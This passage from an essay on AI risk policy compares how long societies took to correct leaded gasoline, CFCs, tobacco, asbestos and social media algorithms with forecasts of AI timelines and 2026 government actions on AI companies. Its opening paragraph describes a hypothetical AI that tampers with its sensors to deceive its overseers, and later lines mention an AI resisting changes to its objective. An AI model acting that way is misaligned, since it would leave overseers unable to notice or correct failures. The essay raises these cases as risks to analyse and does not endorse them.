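If the score is off by at most $\varepsilon$ in every situation, the system's choice is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one, so small errors everywhere do little harm. Jenner and Treutlein worry more about a score that is nearly right in most situations and disastrously wrong in a few. Their example is an AI system that tampers with its sensors so that everything looks fine to the people watching. Those people would see no reason to edit the objective, just as the regulators near DuPont's plant saw no reason to restrict PFOA. Being able to edit the objective is a real advantage, as LeCun argues, but people can use it only after they notice that something is wrong.

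### Slow adoption as a source of time

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that institutions will have time to adapt because putting a new capability to use takes longer than inventing it. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. If AI spreads through hospitals, banks and governments at a similar pace, people will see many of its failures while they are still small.

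Narayanan (2026) still defends this view in *What will be left for us to work on?*, but makes an exception for a sudden break such as *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He also argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

Slow adoption protects most against harms that grow with use, as the harm from leaded gasoline did. It protects much less against an AI system that becomes dangerous inside the company that built it, before any customer has it. The disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore largely about whether and how quickly recursive self-improvement will happen.

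### Whether a correction would come in time

A correction succeeds only if the correction lag, L, is shorter than T, the time from the first credible warning to the point of no return. Nobody knows when that point will come for AI. Forecasts of when AI will outperform the best humans at nearly everything give a rough substitute for that date. The point of no return could come earlier or later, or never if such systems turn out to be easy to control.

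Forecasters at the AI Futures Project give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, assuming nobody substantially slows development on purpose (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI.

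In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the median date for full automation at 2040. Erdil doubts that AI systems could speed up research very much without much more computing power.

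The starting date is just as uncertain. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that people might be unable to stop a fast machine with the wrong purpose. Nick Bostrom argued the point at length in *Superintelligence* in 2014. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that AI posed a risk of extinction. The statement included no reasons, but other signers, including Bengio, had already published their reasons.

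| Date of the warning | T if the point of no return is 2027 | T if it is 2030 | T if it is 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 67 years | 70 years | 80 years |
| 2014 | 13 years | 16 years | 26 years |
| 2023 | 4 years | 7 years | 17 years |

The historical lags were 16 years for CFCs, 59 for tobacco in the United States (counting from the German study of 1939), 63 for leaded gasoline in the United States and 100 for asbestos in Britain. The lag for fossil fuels is 61 years so far. If the lag for AI began in 1960, one as long as that for CFCs, tobacco or leaded gasoline would end before the point of no return, even if that point comes in 2027. If it began in 2023, only a lag as short as that for CFCs would end in time. It would end in 2039, so the point of no return would have to be as late as 2040.

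The 1960 row is less reassuring than it looks, because 66 of those years have already passed without a correction. For any single harm, moving the date of the warning changes L and T by the same amount, so it can't change whether the correction comes in time. The date matters here only because the lags come from other harms, so the AI warning should be similar in kind to the warnings about those harms. William Mansfield Clark warned about a fuel additive that had already poisoned workers, and Molina and Rowland warned about gases that were already in the air. Wiener wrote about machines that nobody could yet build. The warnings of 2023 are the closest match because companies were already selling powerful AI systems by then, although 2014 is also a defensible choice.

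With either of those dates, a correction as slow as those in the five main cases would not be complete before 2030. This is the best numerical support for Russell's reading of the record, but it depends heavily on forecasts of AI, which can change quickly. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures forecaster who expected the fastest progress, gave only even odds that AI could replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. By November all the AI Futures forecasters thought this would likely happen in 2027.

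In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had progressed in 2025 at about 65% of the pace in their published scenario, and later revised this to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's jump to superintelligence would finish around mid-2029. That would add about two years to T, which is still far short of 16.

AI could also surpass human experts before the median date. Erdil gives roughly a 20% chance that it will surpass every human expert before 2029, which would make T, counted from 2023, less than six years. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, is more worried. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down.

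Some partial measures came much sooner than the full corrections. New York City banned leaded gasoline two years after Clark's warning, and the United States announced its ban on CFC aerosols three years after the warning about CFCs. A measure that quick could arrive in time even if T were only four years. It would be especially useful if it slowed AI development, because that would delay the point of no return. But if the warning came in 2023 and the point of no return would otherwise come in 2027, the delay would have to be more than 12 years to leave time for a correction as slow as the one for CFCs.

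### Recommendation algorithms

The algorithms that choose what people see on social media are a useful intermediate case. They are literally optimizers, but they have no plans of their own and belong to ordinary companies.

In 2019 LeCun offered Facebook as evidence that people can fix a bad objective. He wrote that it had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell replied that this proved his own point, because Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people for hours every day, something LeCun had said only very foolish designers would do. Russell was glad that Facebook could reset the objective, but the new one still served a company that maximized profit, and "we cannot switch it off".

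In 2018 Facebook adopted a new objective, favoring posts that would make people interact with one another. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, based on internal documents, that the company's own researchers had found that the change rewarded angry posts. Facebook had changed the objective quickly, as LeCun said people could, but the replacement was also flawed.

Russell also thought this kind of harm would be harder to correct than pollution, because a government can measure and tax smoke but can't easily put a price on manipulating people. American courts have since tried to address part of the problem. On March 25, 2026, one day after a verdict in New Mexico, a Los Angeles jury found that YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had harmed a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The judge refused to overturn the $6 million award (Law360, *Meta, YouTube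 Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

A larger case went to trial in Oakland in August. Bansal (2026), in *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*, reports that four states were the first of 29 to try claims that Meta had broken their consumer protection laws. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company put profit ahead of safety and focused on how often and how long people used its products. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the idea that Facebook had abandoned its old objective, even if the algorithm no longer used time spent as a criterion.

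Meta settled on August 26, before Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta must limit teenagers' use at night, hide their like counts by default and let them switch to a feed not personalized by an algorithm. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff and data, but the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the deal doesn't restrict infinite scroll.

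Meta guaranteed $12 billion in its settlement with the states. Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) puts Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion, so the guaranteed payment is about three weeks' revenue. Meta will pay about $5 billion more, and accept stricter limits on teenagers' use, only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap take on similar obligations. DuPont likewise preferred a worldwide limit on CFCs to one that applied only to American producers.

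The settlement came five years after newspapers reported that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers, and nine years after the psychologist Jean Twenge publicly linked smartphones and social media to teenagers' worsening mental health. Both intervals are shorter than any of the five main correction lags. But it is too early to call the settlement a correction, because nobody knows whether it will end most of the harm. Researchers still disagree about how much of the decline in teenagers' mental health social media caused, so the company did not cause all of the delay.

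Meta's engineers could have hidden every teenager's like counts with a software update at any time in those years, and the algorithm would not have resisted. Being able to edit the algorithm's objective made the fix easy to carry out, but it did not make Meta willing to do so. These states spent years trying to overcome that unwillingness, and an AI system that resisted changes would add a second obstacle.

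### Government action on AI companies in 2026

AI companies have already faced binding orders. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework to give the government early access to top models, and explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement. An October analysis in Lawfare nevertheless called the result a de facto licensing system.

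The order to Anthropic came three years after the warnings of 2023, about as quickly as the first rules on leaded gasoline and CFCs. The government also used a power it already had, whereas the Food and Drug Administration had no authority over cigarettes until 2009. The order is good evidence that a state can still take an AI model off the market quickly when it wants to.

The withdrawal showed that an American company would obey the order, but it did not test whether an AI system would. A similar order would have much less effect on a model that anyone can download, because copies would already be on computers worldwide. Export controls mainly exist to keep technology away from foreign rivals, so the order is weak evidence about how the government would respond to a risk of losing control of AI. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information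 about its testing framework, so outsiders can't easily judge how well the framework works.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. According to CBS News, the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Axios reported. The tobacco companies' files came out about forty years after the Plaza Hotel meeting, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI face demands for theirs while their industry is young. An inquiry like this could reveal an incident that a company had kept to itself, the kind of information regulators most lacked in the PFOA case.

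The agency is relying on its power over unfair or deceptive practices, which suited the cases against tobacco companies because they had denied the danger. That power may suit AI less well, because it is harder to accuse a company of hiding a risk when it says openly that its technology could kill everyone. Warning labels protected cigarette manufacturers in much the same way.

### Warnings in place of denials

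Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, sees the industry's warnings about extinction as a new way to avoid regulation. Tobacco companies asked for more research into a present harm, while AI executives talk about a future catastrophe. He argues that this talk makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and makes the companies look like the only ones who can handle their own creations. In March 2023, Elon Musk and several other executives asked for a pause in building new language models, but Kayser-Bril says none of them paused. Later that year Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction and praised voluntary rules, and he says she later pushed for a weaker AI Act.

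The sequence fits Kayser-Bril's theory, but it would also fit executives who were sincerely worried and did not want to stop while their rivals carried on. He thinks a secret plan is unlikely. His comparison is stronger on present harms, where some technology companies still behave as tobacco companies did. In the Los Angeles trial, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products.

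If AI companies don't dispute the main danger, governments should lose less time to manufactured doubt than they did with tobacco. But doubt caused only part of the delay. Even Iceland and Sweden, with no large asbestos industry left to protect, took about twenty years to ban asbestos after experts agreed on the danger. They spent some of that time waiting for good substitutes, which a limit on AI development would not require. Still, a twenty-year delay after the warnings of 2023 would last until 2043, three years after Erdil's median date for full automation.
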